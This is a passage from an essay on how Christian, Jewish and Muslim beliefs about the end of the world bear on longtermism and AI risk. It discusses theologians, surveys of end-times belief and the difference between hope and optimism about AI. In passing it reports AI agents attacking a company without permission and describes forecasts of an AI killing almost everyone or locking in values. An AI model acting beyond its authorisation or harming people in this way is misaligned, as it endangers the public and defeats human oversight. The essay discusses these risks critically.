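Theologians may reject any attempt to put a probability on when Christ will return. Jesus told his disciples that it was not for them to know the times (Acts 1:7), and Augustine cited this verse when he told people who were counting the years to relax their fingers. A defender could reply that a probability is not a date, and that it measures human ignorance without limiting God's freedom. But the second letter of Peter warns against scoffers who doubt Christ's promise because everything has gone on as it always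 has, and in Luke 12 the wicked servant assumes that his master will be a long time coming. The scoffers' reasoning is uncomfortably close to the argument that the end is unlikely to come soon because past predictions of it have failed.

A Christian who is convinced by these objections can still accept the argument from the game, because its only premise is that nobody knows the date.

### Rounding errors and lost sheep

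Other Christian critics care more about what longtermism does to love of one's neighbour than about the date. The Acton Institute, an American think tank that promotes free markets on religious grounds, published Joe Carter's *How Eschatology Affects Effective Altruism* in Religion & Liberty Online. Carter argues that secular people have their own eschatology. Some expect machines to design ever smarter machines until people can upload their minds, and he says this leads them to value imaginary future people above real ones.

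Carter's main target is a calculation by Bostrom, who argued that if humanity might spread through space and live as computer simulations, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more than a billion lives. People at an effective altruism conference had reportedly called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. Carter finds this silly and obtuse. He trusts that Christians will be around until the end and will go on serving the poor.

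Carter is right to distrust a method that lets such a tiny reduction in risk outweigh a billion lives. A Christian who expects 3.4 trillion more births can avoid that conclusion, because a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of 3.4 trillion is far less than one life. But she can't dismiss every concern about extinction this way. If she counts the unborn equally and thinks God has not ruled out extinction, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth 34 billion future lives. Carter also mocks people in Silicon Valley for worrying about a "robot apocalypse", but AI agents have since attacked a company without permission. A lethal disease released by an AI would kill the poor people he wants to serve, probably before the rich.

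Maaike Harmsen, a Dutch Reformed theologian, is more sympathetic in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024). She thinks longtermists can remind Christians, especially those who care only about saving souls, to be good stewards. But she warns that people who focus on a distant goal may excuse wrongdoing in pursuit of it. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who cited longtermism as a reason for founding his company and went to prison for fraud. A Christian longtermist has some protection against this, because Aquinas would forbid her to steal, whatever the results.

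Harmsen also writes in Christianity Today that maximising is at odds with how Jesus taught people to love. A shepherd leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one. A woman pours expensive perfume over Jesus, and he defends her when others complain about the waste. The Samaritan helps the wounded man without asking whether this is the best use of his time and money.

These stories show that Christians shouldn't ignore the person in front of them for the sake of a calculation, but not that they should care only about that person. Roser and his co-authors use the parable of the Samaritan to argue for a wider circle of neighbours, and Jesus chose a foreigner as his hero. Even the Samaritan looks ahead a little when he leaves money with the innkeeper and promises to cover any further costs. Martin Luther King said in 1967 that it was not enough to help the victims on the road to Jericho, and that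 people must also change the road so that robbers stop attacking travellers. Making AI safe is likewise a way to prevent harm before there are victims to help.

An essay in the Christian magazine Plough accepts that people have duties to the future but objects to one man's certainty about what the future will be like. It asks whether strong AI will ever exist, and whether the mere possibility should create any obligation. The doubt about whether strong AI will exist has less force than it once did, but the warning against certainty is fair. A medieval mason could be fairly sure that later Christians would want a cathedral, whereas nobody knows what people will need in the year 3000. Much of this objection doesn't apply to AI safety work, because future people will exist only if humanity survives, whatever they turn out to need.

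### What a Christian might do for the far future

Brennan thinks Christian longtermists should have quite different priorities from secular ones. They should be more willing to save money to give away decades or centuries from now, and should work more on making the future good than on preventing human extinction. They should perhaps also work to preserve the church, which is one of the longest-lasting human institutions. One of Brennan's friends, a serious Christian and effective altruist, thinks healing the schism between the Catholic and Orthodox churches might be one of the best causes.

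Patient saving makes sense if humanity is sure to survive, because there will always be someone left to help. The formula gives only a 9% chance that Christ will return before a 200-year fund pays out. But even if humanity survives as promised, a catastrophe in the next ten years could still strike the fund's trustees, bank or beneficiaries. Someone who gives Hubinger's warning any weight has good reason to spend at least some of the money now.

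Preserving the church is a strange choice for Brennan to recommend, given Brennan's own objection about counterfactual impact. A Christian who trusts Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against the church should expect it to survive anyway. Healing the schism is a better candidate, since no one thinks God has guaranteed that it will happen soon.

Brennan's best suggestion is to work on the quality of the future. People could gradually lose control of their economies and governments as they hand decisions to machines, or an AI could fix one set of values in place for centuries. No promise of survival rules out either. Christians for Impact worries about both, and in particular that AI systems could lock in values opposed to Christianity or help governments persecute Christians. Believers would expect Christ's return to end such a regime, but on the formula he might not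 return for 2,000 years.

Wygnański, the priest who argued that humanity might destroy itself, thinks Christians are well placed to decide what a good future would be. In *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future*, he argues that relativists cannot say what they are working towards, whereas people who believe in objective good can try to ensure that what they value endures. He wants them to ask what future people should need, not just what they will need. But they could be confident and wrong. Many Christians once believed that God approved of slavery, and if they had been able to fix their values in place for a thousand years, their descendants could not have corrected them.

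Brennan also suggests that aligning AI is easier if Christianity is true. On a secular view, engineers have to pick out one complicated set of human values from many similar ones that would lead to disaster. If moral truths are facts about the universe, the right goals stand out. But an AI could know these facts without caring about them. According to the letter of James, even the demons believe in God, yet their belief has not made them good. One of Brennan's readers saw superintelligence as a possible Antichrist and compared it to something from C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*.

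Many Christians in the movement seem to share Brennan's doubts about focusing on extinction. In *How to communicate EA to the commonsense Christian*, Joseph, who had been involved with EA for Christians for several years, says many members believe God would not let humanity die out. They therefore worry much less about extinction than about suffering risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), though they still think it prudent to guard against both. Joseph describes the group as open to a "soft" longtermism, because God promised Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, but sceptical of a "hard" one, because the far future is in God's hands.

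This is only one member's impression, and other evidence from the group is mixed. In *Effective Altruism and the Kingdom of God*, Aitken includes AI among the causes that members work on, but most of his own donations go to a fund for things like malaria nets and cash transfers. In August 2025, the EA for Christians newsletter, *Christ and Counterfactuals*, published a guest article called "Is Your Atheism Inflating Your P(Doom)?" P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

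Someone who trusts a promise of survival can reasonably worry more about suffering. If God will keep humanity alive whatever happens, an oppressive AI could not end people's suffering by killing them all. But believers who worry about this would still have to work on much the same problem as people who worry about extinction, since an AI that nobody can control is dangerous whether it kills people or oppresses them.

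### Carob trees and conquered land

Jewish effective altruists have asked about the far future more often than they have offered answers. For an online event, Effective Altruism for Jews asked what Judaism's vision for the far future is and what its texts say about obligations to future generations. In the group's *Frontiers of Jewish Thought*, the scholar David Zvi Kalman was due to make a "Case for Jewish Futurism", on the grounds that rapid technological change no longer fits the stories Jews tell about their history. Hey Alma's *In Today's World, Tzedakah Is More Meaningful Than Ever* (*tzedakah* is the Jewish duty of giving) compares effective altruists' debates about whether to fund poverty relief or the prevention of catastrophes to the arguments of the Talmud's sages. The writer pledges at least a tenth of their income to wherever it will do the most good.

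In a Talmudic story that suits longtermists, a man plants a carob tree that he says will take seventy years to bear fruit. Asked whether he expects to live that long, he replies that his ancestors planted carobs for him, so he is planting for his descendants (Ta'anit 23a). Rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai taught that someone holding a sapling when he hears that the Messiah has come should plant it before going out to greet him. His teaching answers the worry about Christ's return better than any calculation, though he recommends planting a tree, not giving everything to people who may never exist. Jewish law also tells people to help the poor of their own city before those of another. Extending that ordering through time would give the people of the year 3000 low priority.

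Muslims have made a more direct case. EA Forum's *EA and Islam* lists a long post by Zayn A urging Muslims to embrace "Islamic Longtermism". The caliph Umar set a good precedent when he refused to divide conquered farmland among his soldiers because later generations would then have nothing. But he assumed there would be later generations, so his example supports leaving them a fair share more clearly than it supports making sure they exist. Scholars of Islamic law also count the protection of offspring among its main purposes. This comes closer to supporting humanity's survival, though jurists had families in mind and not the species.

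Most Muslim effective altruists have concentrated on poverty, partly because of zakat, the yearly payment that Muslims with enough wealth owe. *Muslims for Effective Altruism*, by Ahmed Ghoor and Kaleem, estimates zakat at about $550 billion a year and reports that no organisation they know of is directing it to the most effective causes. Little of it could go to AI safety research. The Qur'an names eight kinds of recipient, starting with the poor (9:60), and only a broad interpretation of one of them, spending "in the way of God", would cover this research. A Muslim who wants to protect people not yet born will probably have to pay for it with voluntary gifts on top of zakat.

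## Does belief that the end is near weaken support for preventing catastrophe?

The most detailed survey so far suggests that Americans who think the end is near want more done about global dangers than other Americans do, but that those who think God will cause the end want less. This partly supports critics of American evangelicals, who have suspected for decades that people who expect God to end the world soon see little point in protecting it. Their suspicion comes mainly from evangelicals' views on the environment.

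Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, tried out their questions in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. They preregistered the main survey, publishing their hypothesis and plan of analysis before collecting the data. In the American sample, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*.

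In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. So we can't conclude that 28.9% of Americans expect humanity to die out. About four in ten U.S. adults agreed in 2022 that humanity is "living in the end times" (Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is ‘living in the end times’*). Agreeing doesn't necessarily mean expecting the end soon, because many Christians think the last days began with Jesus and have already gone on for two thousand years.

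### Why nearness and divine cause have opposite effects

Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and his colleagues wrote a 25-item questionnaire to measure five beliefs separately.

| Belief | What a high scorer thinks | How high scorers differed from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The end will come soon | They saw global risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
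| Human cause | People will bring about the end | They saw global risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural power will bring it about | They gave less support to extreme action |
| Personal control | I can influence what happens | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Feeling about the end | It will turn out to be good | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

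The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They asked how severe the risk was, how much of it the person would tolerate, and whether the person would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem (about three times what the country spends on defence), imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and the social order.

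StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Neither figure measures support for extreme action.

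Believing that the end is near and believing that God will cause it might have opposite effects on support for preventing catastrophe. Someone who thinks the world could end within twenty years has reason to take each new danger seriously, since it might be the one that ends the world. If they think people will cause the end, they also have reason to try to prevent it, but if they think God will cause it, trying to prevent it may seem futile or even disobedient. Many people hold both beliefs, so a survey that measures only whether people think the end is near can miss both effects.

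The result for divine cause may also partly reflect the actions the researchers chose. Many premillennialists expect the Antichrist to rule the world as a tyrant during the tribulation, so they might oppose martial law no matter how much they worried about pandemics, but still accept laboratory inspections.

The choice of actions might also help explain why people who thought the end would be good gave more support to extreme action. The researchers could not explain this result. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking was responsible, and neither was. Overthrowing the social order is an odd example of preventing a catastrophe, and someone who looks forward to the end of the world might like the idea for its own sake. Separate results for the three actions would help to test this.

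The survey is weak evidence about AI in particular. With respondents divided among five kinds of risk, only about 280 would have answered about technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation. If those 280 were split evenly into people with stronger and weaker belief in a divine cause, and both groups were asked a yes-or-no question about regulating AI, the gap between them would have to be about 17 percentage points to have the usual 80% chance of being detected. A smaller gap could easily be missed.

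### Evangelicals, Muslims and Black Protestants

Among the Christians in the survey, evangelicals scored highest on closeness, divine cause and positive feelings about the end. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs. Nonreligious people scored lowest on closeness and divine cause, but about the same as everyone else on human cause. Older people generally held weaker beliefs about the end than younger people, though UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?* notes that this was not true of evangelicals or Muslims.

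We can't tell from these scores which group would do most to prevent a disaster. An evangelical who thinks that the end is near and that God will cause it has one belief that favours action and another that discourages it. Muslims also scored highest on human cause and personal control, both of which were associated with more support for action. We can only guess that Muslims would therefore support more action, though that would fit the Islamic teaching that a man should plant his palm shoot even as the Hour arrives.

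Black Protestants are a better test of the critics' suspicion that expecting the end makes people indifferent to catastrophe. In the 2022 survey, Pew Research Center found that 76% of people in historically Black Protestant churches thought we were living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelical Protestants, 27% of Catholics and 23% of people with no religion. If the suspicion were right, Black Protestants should be among the most indifferent people in the country, but they are much more worried about climate change than white evangelicals are, and most of them vote for Democrats.

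An earlier poll by the Public Religion Research Institute points the same way, as it suggests that many people who see disasters as signs of the end times also blame climate change. According to Nature World News (2013), 65% of white evangelicals thought recent natural disasters were evidence of the end times, while 75% of non-white Protestants thought they were both evidence of the end times and a result of climate change.

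### The argument over climate change

The suspicion about evangelicals goes back to 1981, when James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, made a remark about Christ's return. News reports took the remark out of context and treated it as the view of evangelicals in general, according to a Reading Religion review of religion scholar Robin Globus Veldman's book *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* (2019).

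Barker and Bearce (2013), two political scientists, tested this idea quantitatively in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*. They theorized that people will make sacrifices today for a later benefit only if they expect the world to last long enough for the benefit to arrive. Someone who believes the earth will last only a limited time should therefore care less about slowing global warming.

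The researchers used a 2007 national election survey that asked people how strongly they agreed, on a four-point scale, that global warming required immediate government action. It also asked whether Jesus would return to earth someday, and 56% said yes. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that the researchers controlled for political ideology, views of the Bible, demographics and climate scepticism. Belief in the Second Coming still lowered the probability of strongly agreeing that immediate action was needed by more than 12 percentage points, and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10.

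Joe Carter, the critic of longtermism, objected in Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* that this question picks out nearly every orthodox Christian, because the Nicene Creed has included Christ's return since 381. This is a serious problem for the theory, because someone who thinks Jesus will return someday has very little reason to neglect the next hundred years. Even the calculation that put the median date of his return at about AD 4000 would reduce the value of benefits a century away by only about 5%, hardly enough to explain a 12-point gap. Billet's results also count against the theory. If a short time horizon made people unwilling to act, those who thought the end was near should have supported extreme action less, but they supported it more.

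Veldman had a different objection, based on 14 months she spent in 2011 and 2012 interviewing conservative Christians and holding nine focus groups, mostly in Georgia. In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, she points out that Barker and Bearce's question combined several claims: that global warming was a problem, that the government should deal with it, that it should act immediately, and that the purpose was to prevent devastation and "catastrophic loss of life". A Christian who disagreed might simply distrust the government, as many of Veldman's interviewees did, partly because they blamed it for taking prayer out of schools.

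Some of the people Veldman met were resigned to disaster. In a focus group at a small-town Pentecostal church, where the pastor preached about the signs of the end, a woman she calls Julie said she didn't want polar bears to die, but that this was part of the world ending as it was supposed to, and that research on the problem was a waste of money. Veldman calls people like Julie "hot" millennialists. In an interview published as *The Gospel of Climate Change Skepticism*, she says "cool" millennialists were far more common. They believed Christ would return but did not think anyone could predict when, and they kept bank accounts and sent their children to college. One of them, Jessa, looked forward to the end times but said "the Bible didn't tell us to be stupid", and that living for God included taking care of the world.

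Julie thought the end was near and wanted less done, but she also thought that God had planned the end, and that mattered more to her than the urgency. Her view therefore may not contradict Billet.

In all nine focus groups, people thought scientists were predicting that climate change would end the world, and they rejected this because the Bible says how the world will end. They doubted that the catastrophe would happen, rather than being resigned to it. The same could be true of many people who score high on divine cause. Wells, for example, thinks that only God will end the world but still wants safeguards on AI. Campaigners might persuade more of these people by talking about an AI disaster that killed millions than by talking about extinction.

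### Politics and the embattled believer

Veldman thinks that end-times belief matters, but only as one of several influences. The most important was what she calls an embattled mentality, the feeling that secular people are pushing Christianity out of American life. Her interviewees associated environmentalists with these secular opponents. She estimates that this feeling shapes how up to a third of American evangelicals view climate change.

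In an interview with Crews (2019), *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, she says their leaders also encouraged climate scepticism. In 2006, 86 prominent evangelicals signed a call for action on climate change. This alarmed leaders of the Christian Right, who wanted to keep control of the movement and were under pressure from allies in business. When lobbying behind the scenes failed, they began a campaign in about 2008 to question climate science on Christian radio and television. Conservative evangelicals then got a "double dose" of scepticism, from Christian media and from secular conservative media.

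This account convincingly explains how scepticism became the normal evangelical view, but it explains Barker and Bearce's result less well, because their data came from 2007, before the main campaign. The sense of embattlement is much older and could explain some of the gap. But interviews in one state can't measure how much each influence contributes, and people often don't know where their own opinions come from.

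If Veldman is right, evangelicals' views on AI will depend less on their doctrine of the millennium than on what their pastors and favourite broadcasters tell them. Their views may also depend on whether evangelicals come to associate AI safety with people who look down on them.

### What the surveys leave open

All these surveys are observational, so they can't prove that beliefs about the end change anyone's attitude to risk. Party affiliation could create the appearance of an effect. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, whatever they think about the end of the world. If 60% of believers in the end times are Republicans and the rest are Democrats, 50% of believers will support it. If 25% of non-believers are Republicans and the rest are Democrats, 67.5% of non-believers will support it, a gap of 17.5 points even though the belief has no effect.

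Researchers can deal with this by comparing people with the same politics, as Barker and Bearce did. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Billet and his colleagues' results held after they controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and fundamentalism. Political orientation also explained less than 6% of the variation in beliefs about the end, so it is unlikely to account for most of their connection with attitudes to risk. But a question about ideology won't distinguish a conservative who listens to Christian radio every day from one who never does. If Veldman is right about the double dose, some of the political influence would remain after the adjustment and look like an effect of religion.

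Political events may also change how near the end feels. Michael Mills, a University of Kent researcher who has studied people who stockpile supplies for a disaster, says the movement has historically leaned right (Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*). Its members' fears grew under Presidents Obama and Biden, and some relaxed after Trump won in 2016, although his win did not make nuclear weapons or pandemics less dangerous. The connection a survey finds between politics and fear of the end might therefore depend on who is president at the time.

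People also don't always act on what they tell pollsters. In an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using chatbots despite this fear isn't necessarily hypocritical, since one person who gives them up makes nobody safer. But it shows that we can't predict much about what a person will do from her fears, and supporting martial law in a questionnaire doesn't commit her to anything.

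The results may not apply outside the United States. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the researchers did not test whether Canadians' beliefs about the end affect how they respond to global risks. In Britain, religion seems to matter less to whether people accept climate change, perhaps partly because no major British party depends on evangelical voters as the Republicans do. *Associations between religiosity and climate change beliefs and behaviours*, a study of British families, estimates that 79% of Christian mothers and 83% of mothers with no religion would say the climate was definitely changing, though Christian mothers were less likely to be concerned about it.

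### A study that could separate belief from politics

A better study of AI would first recruit enough people whose politics and beliefs about the end do not go together in the usual way, especially Black Protestants who vote for Democrats and expect the end soon, and Republicans who don't expect it. Researchers could then compare people who expect the end soon with people who don't within each party. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for a law, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 across two parties.

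The survey questions should distinguish nearness from divine cause, as Billet's do. They should also cover whether God would let AI kill everyone, which his five beliefs leave out. Someone who thinks that God will end the world in a thousand years, but that nothing will stop people from wrecking it first, might answer quite differently from someone who trusts a promise of survival, even if both score high on divine cause. The survey should include separate questions on whether AI is dangerous, whether anyone should act, and whether the federal government should, so that distrust of the government isn't mistaken for indifference to extinction. It should cover ordinary measures, such as compulsory safety tests, as well as a ban on superintelligence.

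The researchers could test what people would actually do by giving each person ten dollars to keep or divide among charities, one of which works on AI safety. They could also offer to send a message to each person's representative in Congress.

An experiment could then show how much party loyalty matters. Researchers would randomly divide people into three groups. One would read that Republican leaders support a law requiring safety tests for AI, another that Democratic leaders support it, and the third only a description of the law. If evangelicals' support rises and falls with the endorsement, party loyalty explains much of their position. If people who believe the end will have a divine cause support the law less than others in their party do, whoever endorses it, that belief probably matters too.

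Changing the belief itself would be harder. The researchers might give some Christians a passage arguing that God guarantees human survival, and others the story of Paul's shipwreck, in which the sailors were still needed despite God's promise. But a short passage may not change much. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world predicted how they saw a pandemic, but experiments designed to alter those beliefs did not change how threatened people felt. If the passages had no effect on support for AI safety, the reason might only be that they had not changed anyone's beliefs about providence.

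Following the same people for several years would avoid this problem. *Single-year change in views of democracy and society* shows this is practical. In 2022 and again in 2023, 9,385 Americans answered a survey that included a question about whether chaos in the country was evidence of the end times. About 43% at least somewhat agreed in the first year and 41% in the second, so researchers would probably need to wait longer, or until after a presidential election or a serious AI accident, to see many people change their minds. They could then check whether a person's belief about the end changed before or after their views on AI.

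## How does Christian hope differ from optimism about AI?

Optimism about AI is the judgment that it will probably turn out well, and like any forecast it should change with the evidence. If we take Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction as 10%, he is an optimist about human survival, but a risk that large still gives him reason to worry.

Hope, unlike optimism, doesn't require a good outcome to be likely. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper starts from the everyday use of the word in a lecture transcribed as Engage Wisdom's *Hope Beyond History's Horizon*. Nobody hopes for nightfall, which is coming anyway, or for a glass of wine already within reach. Aquinas similarly says in *Of The Irascible Passions, And First, Of Hope And Despair* that people hope only for what is good, in the future, difficult to get and possible. A patient with a one in fifty chance of recovery can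 therefore hope to recover without being optimistic.

### What Christians hope for

Anyone can have hope of that kind. Christians also count hope as a virtue, alongside faith and love. In *Hope, Considered in Itself*, a later part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a person with this virtue relies on God's help and hopes chiefly for eternal happiness. People may ask God for other things, but only as they bear on eternal happiness. So a Christian can properly hope that humanity will survive AI, but if it doesn't, she has not lost what she mainly hoped for.

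One opposite of hope is despair. In the 1947 edition of *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas says it is no sin for a doctor to despair of curing a patient, or for a man to despair of getting rich. Sinful despair rests on a false belief about God, such as that he will not forgive someone who repents. By this standard, a Christian who concludes that AI will certainly kill everyone has not sinned, though she may be wrong about AI. But if God has promised that humanity will survive, she also holds a false belief about God.

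Aquinas asks whether hope can be certain, given that many hopeful people never reach heaven. He answers that they fail through their own sin, not because God lacks the power or mercy to save them. A hopeful person can therefore be certain about God but unsure of herself. A believer who is sure that humanity will survive AI whatever anyone does has no such doubt about people. By Pieper's definition, she expects humanity's survival but doesn't hope for it.

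### Expecting rescue and doing nothing

The other opposite of hope is presumption, and Aquinas describes two kinds in *Presumption*. One is attempting things beyond one's own powers. He traces this to a desire for glory and says such people are drawn mainly to new things, because novelty wins more admiration. An executive who is sure that his company can control a superintelligence, before anyone has a plan for aligning one, fits this description fairly well.

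Other people rely on God for something he does not give, such as forgiveness without repentance or heaven without good works. Aquinas thinks they hope for too little from God rather than too much, because they belittle his power by expecting him to use it in ways unworthy of him.

A believer who expects God to rescue humanity from AI, and neglects the precautions within her reach, makes a similar mistake, since she too assumes that God will supply the end while she refuses the means. But Aquinas's examples concern salvation, and his term "tempting God" fits her conduct better because it includes neglecting human help without a good reason. In the passage on New Advent, he quotes Augustine's remark that the apostle Paul fled from danger because he had the means to, not because he had stopped believing in God. Aquinas makes an exception for preachers who travel without money to be freer for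 their work. A nurse can therefore leave AI safety to others because her patients need her without tempting God, but an engineer who skips a safety test because he believes God is in charge probably is tempting God.

Aquinas is gentler with someone who sins while intending to stop and repent. An AI company that races to build its systems now and means to make them safe later might ask for the same leniency. But the company may not get the chance to make them safe, just as a sinner may die before repenting.

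### Hope after Hiroshima

The German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann was a schoolboy serving in an anti-aircraft battery in Hamburg in 1943 when a bomb killed the friend standing next to him. He became a Christian as a prisoner of war. In *Theology of Hope* (1964), he argued that God contradicted a world ruled by death and injustice when he raised the crucified Jesus. People who believe this cannot accept the world as it is, so their hope leads them to protest against it.

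Within history, Moltmann expected people to win real but incomplete victories over poverty, oppression and war, as foretastes of God's kingdom, but he believed that only God could raise the dead and make everything new. He later objected to calling nuclear war Armageddon, because this blames God for a human crime. He would presumably have objected to describing an AI catastrophe that way too.

Pieper wrote *Hope and History* (1967) with the possibility of humanity's self-destruction in mind. In the lecture on Engage Wisdom, he recalls that in the 1790s Kant asked whether the human race was improving, declining or staying much the same. Kant ruled out decline at once because it would end with humanity wiping itself out, which he found inconceivable. Pieper thought nobody could call that inconceivable any longer. According to Public Discourse (2021), he also rejected the hopes that thinkers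 had placed in evolution and in Marxist revolution, partly because a perfect society does nothing for the people who die before it arrives.

Pieper expected no triumph within history. In *Prophecy, Apocalyptics, and the End of History*, an excerpt from the book, published online in 2021, he takes the Book of Revelation to mean that history may end in something hardly distinguishable from catastrophe. He mainly has in mind a worldwide tyranny, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who predicts that people will beg to be slaves if someone feeds them. This resembles a dictatorship run with AI much more than a lethal disease. Pieper expected resurrection beyond history, and a new earth in which nothing good from the old one would be lost. If he is right, extinction would not permanently destroy what people had made and loved, though it would still prevent them from making anything more.

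Pope Benedict XVI took up the subject in *Spe Salvi* (2007), an encyclical, or letter to the whole church. He argues that technical knowledge accumulates but goodness does not, because each generation has to choose it afresh. He quotes the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that progress has led from the sling to the atom bomb. Benedict expects people to achieve improvements within history, none of them permanent, and he warns that science could destroy humanity. The kingdom of God will come only as a gift. In the meantime, Christians must struggle to prevent what Kant called the "perverse end" of all things. (Kant meant a reign of fear and self-interest after people had stopped loving Christianity, not death by technology.)

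Benedict also thinks that any arrangement that guaranteed a good world for ever would take away people's freedom, and so would not be good. This counts against hoping for a superintelligence that runs the world perfectly, but not against one that only stops people from destroying themselves, since they would still be free to do nearly everything else, good or bad.

Moltmann hoped for more from politics than the two Catholics did, though none of the three expected God to keep history safe while people did nothing. For AI, this is mostly a difference of temperament. Someone who follows Moltmann might protest against a data centre, while someone who follows Benedict might put more effort into forming the consciences of the people who work there.

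### Between doom and hype

Christopher Watkin of Monash University complains in a 2026 interview with The Gospel Coalition that people tend to become either AI doomers or AI boomers. He wants Christians to admit both that AI speeds up Bible translation and that it depends on badly paid workers, some of whom spend eight to ten hours a day labelling images of torture and child abuse. He says Christians can take a long view because Christianity has outlasted many things, including a Roman Empire that people thought eternal.

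That is good advice about most new technologies. But people survived the fall of Rome, and no tradition has any experience of human extinction.

When the interviewer asks whether his research has left him more worried about AI or less, Watkin answers that he is more excited about God. This is close to hope in Aquinas's sense, because it doesn't depend on what AI does. But he then concludes that Christians need not be particularly worried about AI. That doesn't follow, because a mother can be excited about God and still think that AI may kill her children.

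Watkin says that if AI threatens our existence, it is because of who we are, since AI is a tool that does what people ask. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a counterexample to this, as they are to Wells's similar claim. Watkin is more convincing when he argues that the AI industry is preaching a gospel in which human limits are the problem and intelligence is the saviour. He doubts that intelligence can cure sin. Benedict made the same complaint about Francis Bacon, who he thought had taught people to look to science, instead of Christ, for redemption.

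Hope can also turn into optimism. In WORLD's *Building hope in the age of AI*, Nathan Leamer quotes the political scientist Jon Askonas, who writes that God is the proper object of hope and that only belief in God as the author of history can support the conviction that "all shall be well". Leamer then turns to what AI can do for churches, such as translating one congregation's services into nearly twenty languages. These benefits are real, but they are reasons for optimism about AI, whereas Askonas was writing about hope in God. The words "all shall be well" come from Julian of Norwich, who lived through the Black Death as a child and can hardly have meant that nothing terrible would happen.

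A 2025 blog post, *Could AI Soon Threaten Humanity?*, keeps hope and optimism further apart. It describes a forecast in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and urges Christians to learn about the danger, citing a proverb about the prudent person who sees trouble and takes refuge. It then quotes Paul's assurance that neither death nor any power can separate believers from God's love, and adds superintelligent AI to his list. That assurance would hold even if the forecast came true. An update a few weeks later reported that AI progress seemed to be stalling and called this good news all round. AI has improved enormously since then, which weakens the update's optimism but not Paul's assurance.

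Watts (2026) rejects both dread and utopia in *The AI Doc*, a review of the documentary of the same name. He argues that nobody knows what will happen next and that Christians are still called to love God and neighbour. Not knowing is a poor reason to stop worrying, since people buy insurance because they don't know whether their houses will burn down. Watts is right that the calling is the same, but loving your neighbours may require new things when AI could kill them.

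### If extinction is likely

Pieper would say that a Christian who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still hope. In *The Obscurity of Hope and Despair*, published online in 2021, he takes the martyr as his model. A martyr has no worldly hope left, yet he trusts God for eternal life and does not speak against the world that God made. Pieper warns that it is hard to expect a catastrophe without either losing interest in history or becoming a fatalist. He does not object to hoping that humanity will not destroy itself, but he classes this as natural hope, which is not a virtue.

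To see what difference hope would make, suppose a Christian and an atheist both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 90%. Reducing that risk to 89% would save as many lives in expectation as reducing a 10% risk to 9%. So pessimism alone gives neither of them a reason to stop working on AI safety, and if both want to save lives, they should choose much the same projects.

The atheist and the Christian might behave differently if they became convinced that nothing would work. The atheist could reasonably quit and spend her remaining time with her family. The Christian might quit safety research too, as a doctor who can't cure a patient turns to nursing him. But Benedict says that doing good makes sense even when it achieves nothing outwardly, because God cares how people behave. The Christian would still have reason to pray, to help others repent and to make peace with her enemies.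 Many atheists would also go on being honest and kind to the end, so the difference is smaller than preachers sometimes suggest.

Benedict thinks that without hope in God, people who work for a better future either tire or become fanatics. This is too sweeping, since plenty of secular doctors have worked calmly for decades, and some religious people have become fanatics because they were sure of heaven. More plausibly, a Christian who doesn't think everything depends on her will be less tempted by desperate measures. Pieper says a truly hopeful person will spend her energy on "doing daily whatever is prudent, good, and just" rather than on fighting for grand social plans. With AI, though, prudence may require a plan, because governments take years to negotiate a treaty.

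### Who will make sacrifices for the future?

Wygnański argues that God leaves humanity free to destroy itself, and he also thinks Christians have a better motive for protecting its future. His talk *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future* opens with the stench of the Thames in the 1850s, which reached the Houses of Parliament. Members who feared disease took action that also benefited later generations. He says that people will make a sacrifice for the future only if they accept a moral standard that requires it, see a chance to do something useful and feel motivated to do it.

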